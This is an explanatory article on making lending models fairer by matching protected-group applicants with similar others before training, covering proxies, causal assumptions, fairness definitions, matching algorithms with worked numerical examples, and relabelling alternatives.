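# Matching counterfactual pairs before training: a causal method for making machine-learning models fairer

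## Background: biased training data and the idea of a comparable pair

Machine-learning models that help decide on loans, jobs or parole learn from records of earlier decisions. If those decisions were discriminatory, a model can learn to discriminate too. Researchers in algorithmic fairness, the field that tries to measure and reduce such effects, have proposed many remedies, including matching. Matching pairs each person in a protected group, such as each Black loan applicant, with a similar person outside the group, discards everyone without a partner, and trains the model on the people who remain. The pairs are called "counterfactual" because the partner's outcome stands in for the decision the lender would have made if the applicant had been of another race, which nobody can observe. Researchers disagree about whether a different person's outcome is a valid substitute.

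A lender might have several years of loan applications on file. Each record includes the applicant's race, which is a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the decision should not depend. It also includes covariates, which are the other recorded characteristics, such as income, debt and ZIP code (the US postal area). The label is the recorded decision or outcome that the model learns to predict, which here is the loan officer's approval or refusal. A model trained on these records scores a new applicant by estimating how likely the past loan officers would have been to approve the application. If they held Black applicants to a higher standard, an accurate model will reproduce that standard. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a credit model that maximises overall profit while refusing creditworthy minority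 applicants, because its training data reflect past discrimination by neighbourhood.

### Why deleting the race column is not enough

Deleting race from the data before training may not remove the bias. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people, all with the same income and debts, applied for loans. Of these, 80 white and 20 Black applicants live in a ZIP code called North, and the rest live in one called South. The loan officers ignored ZIP codes and approved 90 percent of the white applicants and 50 percent of the Black applicants.

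The lender now deletes race from the file and trains a model on the rest. The loan officers approved 82 of the 100 applicants in North and 58 of the 100 in South, so the model gives every northern applicant a score of 82 percent and every southern applicant a score of 58 percent. If the lender approves everyone who scores above 70 percent, every northern applicant gets a loan and no southern applicant does. The lender then approves 80 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of Black applicants. The gap between the groups was 40 percentage points under the loan officers and is 60 points under the model, even though race was not an input.

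ZIP code is a proxy here, a covariate from which a model can partly infer the protected attribute. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood, follows the same pattern, and *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination* (2015) treats it as the typical case of indirect discrimination. The lender in the example could delete ZIP code as well, but real files have many columns that carry some information about race. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) notes that an address often predicts race quite accurately and that word choice may reveal gender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls such columns redundant encodings and rejects "fairness through unawareness", the usual name for deleting the protected attribute, because of them.

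Deleting a sensitive attribute can even introduce unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer whose model uses only the car's colour will charge that group more. A linear model that uses both colour and race can subtract the group's preference for red cars, leaving only the part of the colour signal that comes from aggressive driving.

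### Where a lender can intervene

Remedies differ in the point at which they enter the process. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, use the customary division into three:

- Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by giving some records more weight, by resampling, or by transforming the covariates so that they carry less information about the protected attribute.
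- In-processing changes the training, often by adding a penalty for unfair predictions to the error that the training minimises.
- Post-processing leaves the data and the model alone and adjusts the predictions, for instance by setting a separate approval threshold for each group.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite an earlier review of 341 studies, which classified 123 under pre-processing, 212 under in-processing and 56 under post-processing, with some in more than one category.

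Matching is a form of pre-processing. It selects records without changing their values, so the lender can train any kind of model on the selection. The lender needs data on race to form the pairs, even if the model never uses it.

### Pairs of testers

Investigators of discrimination used comparable pairs long before anyone trained a model on loan files. In situation testing, two trained testers who are alike except for race or sex apply for the same job, home or loan, and the investigator compares how the employer, landlord or lender treats them. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development and the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, have run such tests in housing markets since the late 1970s. Economists usually call this method an audit study, and American regulators usually call it paired or matched-pair testing.

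*Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets* (2024), a report from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, shows how much work it takes to make two people comparable. In 2023 the bureau and the Department of Justice sent 50 pairs of testers to 50 bank branches in two counties, one in Virginia and one in New York. Each pair had a Black tester and a white tester of the same sex. Both posed as small-business owners who wanted to expand, and typically asked to borrow about a fifth of the business's annual revenue. They rehearsed the conversation in training and made a practice visit to a branch outside the sample. They then visited the same branch several days apart, and each recorded their meeting and filled in a survey of more than 70 items.

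The two financial profiles in a pair were similar but not identical, because two identical customers might have made a bank employee suspicious. Credit scores, for example, differed by only a few points. The coordinators always gave the Black tester the slightly stronger profile, so any effect of the financial differences would make it harder to find that the bank had favoured the white tester.

*All Other Things Being Equal* (Turner, Freiberg and colleagues, 2002), a study of mortgage lenders, describes two female testers, one white and one Black, who saw the same loan officer in the Los Angeles area two days apart. Both said they were first-time buyers and asked how much they could borrow. The officer estimated a loan of $332,500 for the white tester and $237,500 for the Black tester, and gave only the white tester a complete application package. A single pair is weak evidence of discrimination,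 since an officer's advice may vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to race. Turner and colleagues therefore ran about 250 tests in Los Angeles and Chicago and compared how often the white tester fared better with how often the minority tester did.

### Pairs in old records

A lender that wants to train a model already has thousands of completed decisions and can search them for pairs instead of arranging new ones. Data miners have adapted situation testing in this way. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) gives the example of a woman with an annual salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 whose loan application a bank has refused. The investigator searches the bank's records for women and men with similar salaries and balances, and compares the decisions the two groups received. Matching before training uses the same kind of search, but to build a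 training set rather than to test a complaint. A matched pair is two real people from different groups whose chosen covariates are equal or close.

Using records instead of testers allows larger studies and brings in real applicants, including the doubtful cases that studies with uniformly well-qualified testers leave out. But it gives researchers less control over the comparison. A test coordinator writes both profiles and so knows how they differ, whereas two people in a file are matched only on the columns that somebody recorded and chose to compare. The loan officer may have known something about one of them that never reached the file. Some applicants will have no counterpart in the other group. Records may also miss obstacles that arise before a formal application, as the CFPB report notes, so a person whom a bank employee talked out of applying is missing from the training set.

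Being alike also means something different for real applicants than for testers. A tester's income is set by a script, so race did not affect it, but a real applicant's income depends on schooling, hiring and promotion, and race may have affected any of these. A Black and a white applicant with the same salary may therefore have reached it from quite different starting points. Alvarez and Ruggieri cite the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann's objection that comparing people at equal salaries ignores this influence. The objection matters in law as well as in statistics, because a discrimination complaint commonly depends on a "comparator", a similar person outside the protected group. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) describes the comparator as a counterfactual representation of the complainant, which makes the choice of comparator a causal question.

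### Potential outcomes and a causal graph for lending

Statisticians put that question in terms of potential outcomes. For a Black applicant whom a lender refused, Y(Black) is the decision she received, and Y(white) is the decision she would have received had she been white. The effect of race on the decision is the difference between the two. Only Y(Black) is recorded, and more data cannot reveal her Y(white). In its place, matching uses the recorded decision on the white applicant she is paired with.

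Whether that is a good substitute depends on how race, the covariates and the decision influence one another. Researchers write down their assumptions about this as a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) draw a small causal graph for lending in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. One arrow runs directly from race to the loan decision, while a second path runs through ZIP code and a third through income. We can add the applicant's age, with an arrow from age to the decision and a dashed line between age and race to show that the two are associated although neither causes the other.

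Income and ZIP code are mediators in this graph, meaning covariates that the protected attribute affects and that carry part of its influence to the decision. Age is a confounder. In general, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Hardly anything in a loan file could cause the applicant's race, so *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the word more broadly, for covariates that are associated with the protected attribute but not affected by it. Suppose the Black applicants in a county are younger on average and the lender prefers older borrowers. Approval rates will then differ by race even if race has no effect on any decision. Adjusting for age removes this part of the gap because it blocks the non-causal path between race and the decision (*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated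 Reporting*, 2026).

"Proxy" refers to what a model can infer from a column, regardless of the column's place in the graph. ZIP code and income are both proxies and mediators. In the insurance example, car colour is a proxy but not a mediator, because painting a car red doesn't cause accidents.

The data alone do not determine where a column belongs in a causal graph. Zhang and colleagues treat ZIP code as an effect of race, while Plečko and Bareinboim list it among the confounders. Zhang and colleagues also draw a moral distinction between their two indirect routes. They count the route through ZIP code as discrimination and the route through income as explainable, because a lender has good reason to consider income. Omitting an arrow from a graph is a stronger assumption than drawing one because, as Plečko and Bareinboim stress, it rules out an effect that an arrow would only allow for.

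### Three definitions of a fair model

Three fairness criteria recur in the literature on matching and competing methods. In the formulas below, A is the protected attribute (0 or 1 for the two groups), X is the set of covariates, Y is the label, and Ŷ is the model's prediction (1 means approval).

Demographic parity holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

In words, the model approves the same share of each group.

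Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, holds when

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

Among people with the same label, the model approves the same share of each group.

The model in the North and South example fails both tests, since it approves 80 percent of white and 20 percent of Black applicants whatever their label. A model that copies every decision of the old loan officers satisfies equalized odds perfectly, because those decisions are the labels and it therefore makes no errors in either group, but it misses demographic parity by the officers' own 40 points. The value of equalized odds as a fairness test thus depends heavily on the label. Hardt and colleagues had in mind outcomes such as whether a borrower defaults, and Loftus and colleagues warn that equalized odds allows a model to preserve a bias already in the label.

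Counterfactual fairness, the criterion of Kusner and colleagues, concerns individuals. It holds when, for every possible prediction y and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute,

P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute, A, been different. Ŷ(a′) is the prediction for the same person after changing A to a′, along with every change in the covariates that would follow from it. Computing it takes a structural causal model, a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes. Kusner and colleagues emphasise that this counterfactual comparison differs from comparing two people with the same covariates.

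Whether the North and South model is counterfactually fair therefore depends on the causal graph. If race affects where people live, some Black applicants in South would have lived in North had they been white, and the model would have approved them, so it is not counterfactually fair. If ZIP code is associated with race but not affected by it, changing an applicant's race would not change where they live, so the same model is counterfactually fair.

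## The case for matching: pair similar people, then train on the pairs

An analyst who uses a structural causal model to test a lending model for counterfactual fairness has to assume some of its equations, such as the one for how much race affects income, because the data don't determine them all. Advocates of matching want to avoid those assumptions. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization*, Ghoba and Colaner (2021) paired Black and white mortgage applicants instead, because they worried that a causal model would add its own bias.

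They also argue that matching is "transparent and easy to understand for a non-technical audience". A regulator who doubts a matched pair can compare the two loan files, whereas challenging a structural causal model means disputing its equations. Liu, Dieng and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Almost Matching Exactly for Causal Inference*, give the same reason for the heavy use of matching in the social and health sciences.

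A matched pair consists of two real applicants, and the lender's decision about each is on file. A simpler method is to copy one applicant's record and change only the entry for race. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, rejects such copies because many other columns are correlated with the protected attribute. A copy of a Black applicant's record that keeps her ZIP code and work history may describe a white applicant of a kind the lender rarely sees. The copy also has no label, because no loan officer ruled on it.

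Statisticians developed matching to study treatments such as drugs and job-training programmes by comparing people who had received the treatment with similar people who had not. Fairness researchers use the protected attribute as the treatment. For example, *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Khademi, Lee and colleagues, 2019) estimates what a woman would have earned as a man by finding the man most similar to her on the other recorded characteristics and using his salary.

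Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, a widely used review, recommends separating the design of a study from the analysis of its outcomes. Researchers form the pairs without looking at the outcomes, so they cannot pick pairs that give a convenient answer. A lender can follow the same rule by hiding the approval column until the pairs are final. Stuart adds that matching shows where the two groups are too different to compare. A regression will produce an estimate for a Black applicant even if no white applicant resembles her, but a matching program will leave her unmatched, so the analyst will notice that the comparison is missing.

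Another argument from statistics applies less directly to training. If every pair matches exactly, the difference in average outcomes estimates the treatment's effect without a further model, as *Propensity Score Matching* (2024) explains. If the pairs match only roughly, the analyst still needs a regression to adjust for the remaining differences, but *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies* (2022) proves that matching makes the result less sensitive to the regression's form. A lender training a model to predict approvals doesn't get this benefit because it isn't estimating an effect, but it still gets covariate balance, meaning the covariates have the same distribution in both groups. In balanced data, an applicant's income and debts don't help predict their race, so a model that isn't given race cannot use them as proxies for it.

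Advocates of matching disagree about what a matched pair shows. Ghoba and Colaner treat the two people in a pair as each other's counterfactuals. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* also matches people across groups, on financial characteristics that ought to determine creditworthiness, but states, "We do not claim causal counterfactual validity." On this weaker view, a pair is a fair comparison between two borrowers, even if neither shows what would have happened to the other.

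### From a loan file to a training set

Suppose the lender has a file of past applications and wants to train a model on matched pairs. The work has six steps.

1. The lender chooses the covariates that the members of a pair must share, such as income, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the debt-to-income ratio (monthly debt payments as a share of monthly income). Stuart advises against matching on anything the treatment may have affected. That is awkward advice when the treatment is race, because income is a mediator.
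2. It sorts each numerical covariate into buckets, ranges of values that it will treat as equal. One of Ghoba and Colaner's income buckets runs from $53,000 to $107,000. Some methods of pairing skip this step and measure distances between the original values.
3. It pairs each Black applicant with a white applicant who has the same or similar values on all the chosen covariates.
4. It discards everyone without a partner. Most of these people will be white if the file contains many more white than Black applicants.
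5. It checks whether the two groups now have similar covariates. If they don't, it changes the buckets or the method and repeats the earlier steps.
6. It trains a model on the remaining records, with the race column left out. The buckets have done their work by now, so the model can use each person's actual income.

The usual balance check in the fifth step compares the groups one covariate at a time, using the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the covariate's standard deviation. The textbook chapter *Selection on Observables* recommends a value below 0.1 in either direction. Its worked example compares 185 trainees in a job-training programme with 429 people who received no training, so here training is the treatment and race is an ordinary covariate. One-to-one matching cut the difference in age from 0.31 standard deviations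 to 0.07. But the share of Black people was still 84 percent among the trainees and 47 percent among their matches, a standardised difference of about 1.03, because the data contained 156 Black trainees and only 87 untrained Black people, and each untrained person could be matched only once. A method that let one untrained person be matched to several trainees reduced the difference to about 0.01.

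Two groups can have the same averages and still differ in their combinations of covariates. One group's high earners might carry large debts, for instance, while the other group's high earners carry none. Iacus, King and Porro (2012), in *Causal Inference without Balance Checking*, therefore compare whole distributions. They divide the data into cells, one for each combination of buckets, and compute

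L₁ = ½ Σ |f − g|,

where f and g are the shares of the two groups that fall into a cell and the sum runs over all cells. L₁ is 0 if the groups have identical distributions and 1 if they have no cell in common. A value of 0.6 means that 40 percent of the two distributions overlap.

Ghoba and Colaner used a check that suits training even better. They held out a quarter of the pairs, trained a model on the rest to predict race from the other columns, and tested it on the held-out pairs. If the model does hardly better than chance, it has found no column or combination of columns that works as a proxy for race, though a stronger model might still find one.

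### Three ways to choose a partner

Pairing methods define similarity differently. In an invented example, Reed, a Black applicant, earns $60,000 and has a debt-to-income ratio of 35 percent. Reed could be paired with any of three white applicants. The table compares each of them with Reed on the measures that the three methods use.

| Applicant | Income | Debt-to-income ratio | Same buckets as Reed? | Distance from Reed | Propensity score |
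|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed | $60,000 | 35% | – | – | 0.119 |
| Adams | $52,000 | 34% | No | 0.22 | 0.130 |
| Baker | $105,000 | 35% | Yes | 1.13 | 0.052 |
| Clark | $90,000 | 45% | No | 1.25 | 0.119 |

Coarsened exact matching pairs Reed with Baker, nearest-neighbour matching pairs her with Adams, and propensity-score matching pairs her with Clark.

#### Coarsened exact matching

Coarsened exact matching sorts covariates into buckets and pairs people who fall into the same bucket on every one. Iacus and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows:

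1. Replace every value with its bucket.
2. Sort the records into cells, so that everyone in a cell has the same bucket on every covariate.
3. Delete every cell that contains only one of the two groups.
4. In each remaining cell, draw equal numbers from the two groups at random and pair them.
5. Put the original values back.

Reed and Baker both fall into the income bucket from $53,000 to $107,000, so the algorithm treats them as equal even though their incomes differ by $45,000. Adams earns only $8,000 less than Reed but falls below the $53,000 boundary, so the algorithm treats those two as different.

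Iacus and colleagues recommend that analysts set the boundaries from their knowledge of the subject. For example, analysts can divide years of education by high school, college and postgraduate degrees, and use wider buckets for higher incomes. Software can also set the boundaries automatically. Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, describes a common default that takes the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, adds 1 and rounds up, which gives 10 buckets per covariate for a sample of 300.

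The method's main attraction is that the analyst sets the largest possible mismatch in advance. Two partners can never differ in income by more than the width of their bucket, and narrowing the income buckets does not loosen the limit on any other covariate. However, the analyst cannot choose how many people will find a partner. Eight covariates with five buckets each produce 390,625 cells, and most will be empty or hold a single person. Stuart cites a 1947 study that began with 671 treated and 523 untreated people and found only 23 pairs that agreed exactly on six categorical covariates.

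If the lender doesn't want to discard so many records, it can skip the random draw in the fourth step and keep everyone in the cells that contain both groups. Each Black applicant then gets a weight of 1, and each white applicant in cell c gets the weight

(W / B) × (B_c / W_c),

where W and B are the total numbers of white and Black applicants in the remaining cells and W_c and B_c are their numbers in cell c. White applicants count for more in cells where they are scarce relative to Black applicants. After weighting, the white applicants are spread over the cells in the same proportions as the Black applicants.

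#### Nearest-neighbour matching

Nearest-neighbour matching needs a single number for the distance between two people. In the table, the distance is the ordinary straight-line distance after dividing each covariate by its standard deviation, which is $40,000 for income and 10 percentage points for the debt-to-income ratio in this example. Without that division, a dollar of income would count as much as a whole percentage point of debt. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which also allows for correlations between covariates:

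D = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − x′).

Here x and x′ are the two people's lists of covariates, and Σ is the matrix of the covariates' variances and covariances. If the covariates are uncorrelated, D is the square of the distance in the table.

The simplest algorithm works through the Black applicants one by one:

1. Compute the distance from the applicant to every white applicant who is still available.
2. Pair the applicant with the closest one.
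3. Reject the pair if the distance exceeds a maximum, called a caliper.
4. Remove the white partner from the pool and go on to the next applicant.

The order of the applicants matters, because an early applicant may take the partner that a later one needed more. Optimal matching avoids this by choosing all the pairs together to minimize the total distance. Stuart reports that the two approaches tend to select much the same people but that optimal matching pairs them better. The simple version may therefore be enough for training alone, because the model learns from pooled records that don't include the pairings. The pairings matter if the lender later wants to compare predictions within pairs.

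The lender can also return each partner to the pool after a match, which is called matching with replacement. Paired applicants are then more alike, but the same few white applicants may appear in many pairs, and a loan officer's odd decision about one of them will count several times in training.

Distances also have a weakness when the data include many covariates. Liu and colleagues point out that covariates unrelated to the outcome can dominate the calculation, so people are paired with others who resemble them in ways that do not matter. Their algorithm uses a separate set of records to learn how important each covariate is, then looks for a partner who matches exactly on the most important combination of covariates for which any partner exists.

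#### Propensity-score matching

Propensity-score matching reduces all the covariates to one number. The propensity score is the estimated probability of belonging to the protected group, given the covariates:

e(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x),

where A = 1 stands for Black applicants and A = 0 for white applicants. The lender estimates it by training a model to predict race from the other columns, usually a logistic regression. In Reed's example the regression is

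ln[e / (1 − e)] = −2.9 − 0.02 × (income in thousands of dollars) + 0.06 × (debt-to-income ratio in percent).

The left-hand side is called the logit of the score. For Reed it is −2.9 − 1.2 + 2.1 = −2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.119. The lender then runs the nearest-neighbour algorithm, using the difference between two people's logits as the distance between them. A common caliper is 0.2 standard deviations of the logit (*Propensity Score and Instrumental Variable Techniques in Observational Transplantation Studies*), and Khademi and colleagues used 0.25.

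Clark earns $30,000 more than Reed and has a debt-to-income ratio 10 points higher. In the regression these differences cancel out, so his score equals hers. Pairing such different people can still balance the groups. Everyone with a score of 0.119 has the same 11.9 percent chance of being Black, whatever their income and debts. Among those people, race is therefore independent of income and debts, so the Black and white applicants have the same distribution of both. In symbols, A ⊥ X | e(X), where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Partners can differ a great deal, but Wan stresses that the differences go in both directions by chance and average out over many pairs. All this assumes that the regression is close enough to the truth, which is why the balance check matters.

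With this method, the lender can show a regulator that the groups are alike on average, but it can't present Reed and Clark as two similar borrowers. Ghoba and Colaner chose exact matching on buckets because it is simple and they wanted pairs they could compare. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Whence Is A Model Fair?*, use the score to match people across sex, race or age in the test data, and leave the training data unchanged.

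### What the pairs have to satisfy

A partner's outcome is a valid stand-in, on average, only under certain assumptions. In the formulas below, Y(1) is an applicant's potential outcome if Black, and Y(0) is the same applicant's potential outcome if white.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding is

{Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ A | X.

Matching requires that, among applicants with the same recorded covariates, race be unrelated to how the lender would treat each applicant if white and if Black. Suppose loan officers saw credit scores that the file omits, and white applicants had higher scores than Black applicants with the same income and debts. The white partner's approval would then partly reflect his credit score, and the lender would mistake this for an effect of race. Public data on US mortgage applications do lack credit scores, as Ghoba and Colaner acknowledge. Stuart considers the assumption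 less demanding than it sounds, since matching on recorded covariates also balances unrecorded ones to the extent that the two are correlated, but no amount of data can confirm it. Khademi and colleagues instead ask how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. They suppose that the factor makes one member of a pair more likely than the other to belong to the protected group, and raise the assumed odds ratio from 1 until the estimated effect is no longer statistically significant.

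The assumption of overlap is

0 < P(A = 1 | X = x) < 1 for every x.

Both groups must be present at every combination of covariates, or some people will have no match. If the aim is to learn how race affected the Black applicants, losing unmatched white applicants does little harm, but losing Black applicants changes the question to how race affected only those who resemble some white applicant. Iacus and colleagues accept this change as long as the researcher states plainly who was dropped.

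The last assumption has the unwieldy name "stable unit treatment value assumption". One half of it rules out interference, so that a decision about one applicant does not depend on the race of another. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) illustrates how this can fail with an employer who, having hired more people of one political persuasion, becomes more likely to favour that persuasion in later hiring. The other half requires a single well-defined version of the treatment, so that the recorded decision is the potential outcome for the applicant's actual race:

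Y = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0).

In a drug trial, this means that everyone in the treated group takes the drug in the same form, for instance as an injection. Khademi and colleagues consider the requirement "trivially satisfied" for a protected attribute. That is true of the column in the file, which has only two values, but it is much less clear what being of another race would involve. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) works through the case of a prosecutor who reads a file and decides on a charge. If y(z, v) is the prosecutor's decision for race z and other contents v, such as prior record and neighbourhood, then a race effect is any difference of the form

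y(1, v) − y(0, v′).

"The effect of race" depends on the choice of v′. Setting v′ equal to v changes only the race in the file, while letting it differ also changes the record or the neighbourhood, which may make the effect larger or smaller.

Some researchers doubt that race can be a treatment at all. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces this doubt to the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation", which means that only things somebody could in principle change have well-defined effects. It also cites VanderWeele and Robinson, who recommend asking about factors that are easier to change, such as education or socioeconomic status. Someone who matches on income and debt has in effect chosen a narrow version of the treatment, in which race changes and the applicant's finances stay the same, much as in the paired tests of lenders.

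A lender can balance its training data without settling these disputes, because it can check whether income predicts race in the matched file. The assumptions about confounding and versions matter when the lender wants to call the remaining difference in approval rates an effect of race.

### What matching changes in the learned model

An invented example shows how balanced data affect a model that isn't given race. Suppose income is the only covariate and has two buckets, high and low. Loan officers approved high-income applicants more often, and in both buckets they approved Black applicants 10 percentage points less often than white applicants. We assume this difference is discrimination and call it the race penalty.

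| | High bucket | Low bucket |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 950 | 100 |
| Black applicants | 50 | 100 |
| White approval rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Black approval rate | 0.80 | 0.70 |

A model that knows only the bucket can do no better than to predict the bucket's overall approval rate. If a share s of the people in a bucket is Black, that rate is

(1 − s) × (White approval rate) + s × (Black approval rate).

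In the high bucket, s is 0.05, so the model learns 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.895. In the low bucket, s is 0.50, so the model learns 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.75.

The same formula equals the White approval rate minus s times the race penalty. The model subtracts half a percentage point from scores in the high bucket and 5 points from scores in the low bucket, because more of the Black applicants are in the low bucket. Loan officers approved high earners 10 points more often than low earners of the same race. The model scores them 14.5 points apart, and the extra 4.5 points come from using income as a proxy for race. White applicants in the low bucket also get lower scores, because the model cannot distinguish them from Black applicants in the same bucket.

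To match the applicants, the lender keeps all 150 Black applicants, all 100 white applicants in the low bucket and a random 50 of the white applicants in the high bucket. Half of the people in each bucket are now Black, so s is one half in both. The model learns 0.85 for the high bucket and still 0.75 for the low one. This 10-point gap is the same as the gap among applicants of the same race, so it no longer includes any of the race penalty.

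To see the effect on the groups, apply both models to all 1,200 original applicants.

| | Average score, White | Average score, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.083 |
| Trained on matched pairs | 0.840 | 0.783 | 0.057 |

The gap falls by almost a third, and the rest comes from the difference in incomes. About 90 percent of white applicants are in the high bucket, compared with only 33 percent of Black applicants. Multiplying this difference of 57 percentage points by the 10-point difference between the buckets gives the remaining gap of 0.057. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether income is a legitimate reason for a lender to treat people differently, which matching cannot establish. The example is also simplified because the model uses only the income bucket. A real model uses exact incomes, which may still differ between the groups within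 a bucket.

Matching narrowed the gap here without raising anyone's score. The low bucket's score stayed the same and the high bucket's fell, so the average dropped by 1.5 points for Black applicants and 4 points for white applicants. The high bucket's score fell because Black applicants were a minority there, and raising s to one half gave their lower approval rate more weight. Matching would raise the score in a bucket where most people are Black.

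Researchers in insurance arrived at the same formula from another direction. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, start from the price that an insurer would charge if it knew a customer's protected attribute. They show that a price that ignores the attribute is a weighted average of the groups' own prices, with weights that depend on how likely someone with the customer's covariates is to belong to each group:

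μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x),

where d runs over the groups and μ(x, d) is the expected claim of a customer with covariates x in group d. Proxy discrimination enters through P(d | x). Their remedy is to replace it with fixed weights P*(d) that are the same for every customer, and the usual choice is each group's share of all customers. Matched pairs amount to fixed weights of one half.

In the lending example, 12.5 percent of all applicants are Black. Fixed weights of 87.5 percent for white applicants and 12.5 percent for Black applicants give scores of 0.8875 in the high bucket and 0.7875 in the low one. These scores are again 10 points apart and again leave a gap of 0.057 between the groups' averages. The lender gets exactly the same scores by keeping everyone and applying the weights from coarsened exact matching, which count each white applicant about 0.37 times in the high bucket and 7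 times in the low one. The average score for Black applicants then rises to 0.821, compared with 0.798 for the model trained on everyone and 0.783 for the model trained on pairs. On these numbers, weighting has a clear advantage over discarding 900 people, but it makes the model depend heavily on the 100 white applicants in the low bucket.

If loan officers had treated Black and white applicants in the same bucket alike, neither remedy would have changed the scores. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) states more generally that the fixed-weight price equals the price that ignores the protected attribute whenever the outcome is independent of that attribute given the covariates. Even then, the groups may still receive different prices on average. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues,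 2022) constructs a case where this independence holds but the obvious price violates both demographic parity and equalized odds.

A fixed-weight score always lies between the two groups' own rates. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes the insurance equivalent as an interpolation between the groups' prices. So matching averages the race penalty over everyone instead of removing it. If the loan officers' treatment of white applicants is the proper standard, the scores should be 0.90 and 0.80. The matched model gives 0.85 and 0.75, so it lowers the score of every applicant, Black or white, by half the penalty. The officers' unfair refusals are still among the labels, so a lender that wanted to remove the whole penalty would have to change the labels.

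## The case for correcting past decisions instead of selecting people

In the lending example, 15 refusals account for the whole race penalty: 5 among the 50 Black applicants in the high-income bucket and 10 among the 100 in the low-income bucket. If the loan officers had approved those 15 people, a model trained on all 1,200 records would have learned the white approval rates in both buckets. Some researchers therefore compare similar people to find such decisions and change them, while keeping everyone in the training data.

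Their case rests on the distinction between label bias and selection bias in *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024). Label bias means that the recorded label differs from the one the person should have had. The paper's example is an American health-care algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Selection bias means that the records misrepresent the population. This may have happened when the Dutch tax authority built a fraud file largely from citizens' tips, since citizens may have been quicker to report foreigners.

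Choosing different records cannot correct a wrong label. In experiments with both label bias and underrepresentation of the disadvantaged group, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias harmed fairness considerably more. Even with weak label bias (0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1), excluding the disadvantaged group from the training data gave fairer models than including it. This is evidence against any remedy that gives biased labels more weight, as matching did in the high-income bucket.

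### Comparing each applicant with their neighbours

*k-NN as an Implementation of Situation Testing for Discrimination Discovery and Prevention* (Luong, Ruggieri and Turini, 2011) presents a method for finding unjust decisions. For each member of the protected group, the method finds the k most similar people inside the group and the k most similar people outside it, where the analyst chooses k. Similarity depends only on covariates the decision-maker may legally consider, so a lender might include income and leave out ZIP code.

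For a refused Black applicant i, the method computes

Δᵢ = (refusals among the k nearest Black applicants) / k − (refusals among the k nearest white applicants) / k.

The applicant's own refusal does not count. If Δᵢ reaches a threshold τ, the method treats the refusal as discriminatory, and the lender changes it to an approval before training the model.

Suppose the lender refused Reed, the applicant from the earlier example. The lender now sets k = 8 and τ = 0.3. Loan officers refused 6 of the 8 Black applicants most like her and 2 of the 8 white applicants most like her. Her Δ is 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5, which is above τ, so the lender changes her label. If the officers had refused 5 of the 8 white applicants, Δ would be 0.125 and the lender would keep the refusal.

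A comparison using eight neighbours depends less on one odd decision than a matched pair does, but eight is still small. If race had no effect and officers refused half of all applicants like Reed, Δ would reach 0.3 by chance about one time in ten. With k = 32, this would happen about one time in a hundred, but the 32nd neighbour may not resemble Reed much.

The threshold also makes the method poor at correcting a small penalty that affects everyone. In the lending example, if we treat everyone in a bucket as a neighbour, Δ is about 0.10 for all 40 refused Black applicants. A threshold of 0.15 changes none of their labels, while a threshold of 0.05 changes all 40, although only 15 of the refusals were unjust. A model trained without race on the labels from the 0.05 threshold would score the high bucket at 0.905 and the low one at 0.90, so income would hardly matter. The lender could avoid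 this by recomputing the rates after each change. The method works best when discrimination is concentrated, for example in one branch or one type of loan, because Δ is then large for the victims and small for everyone else.

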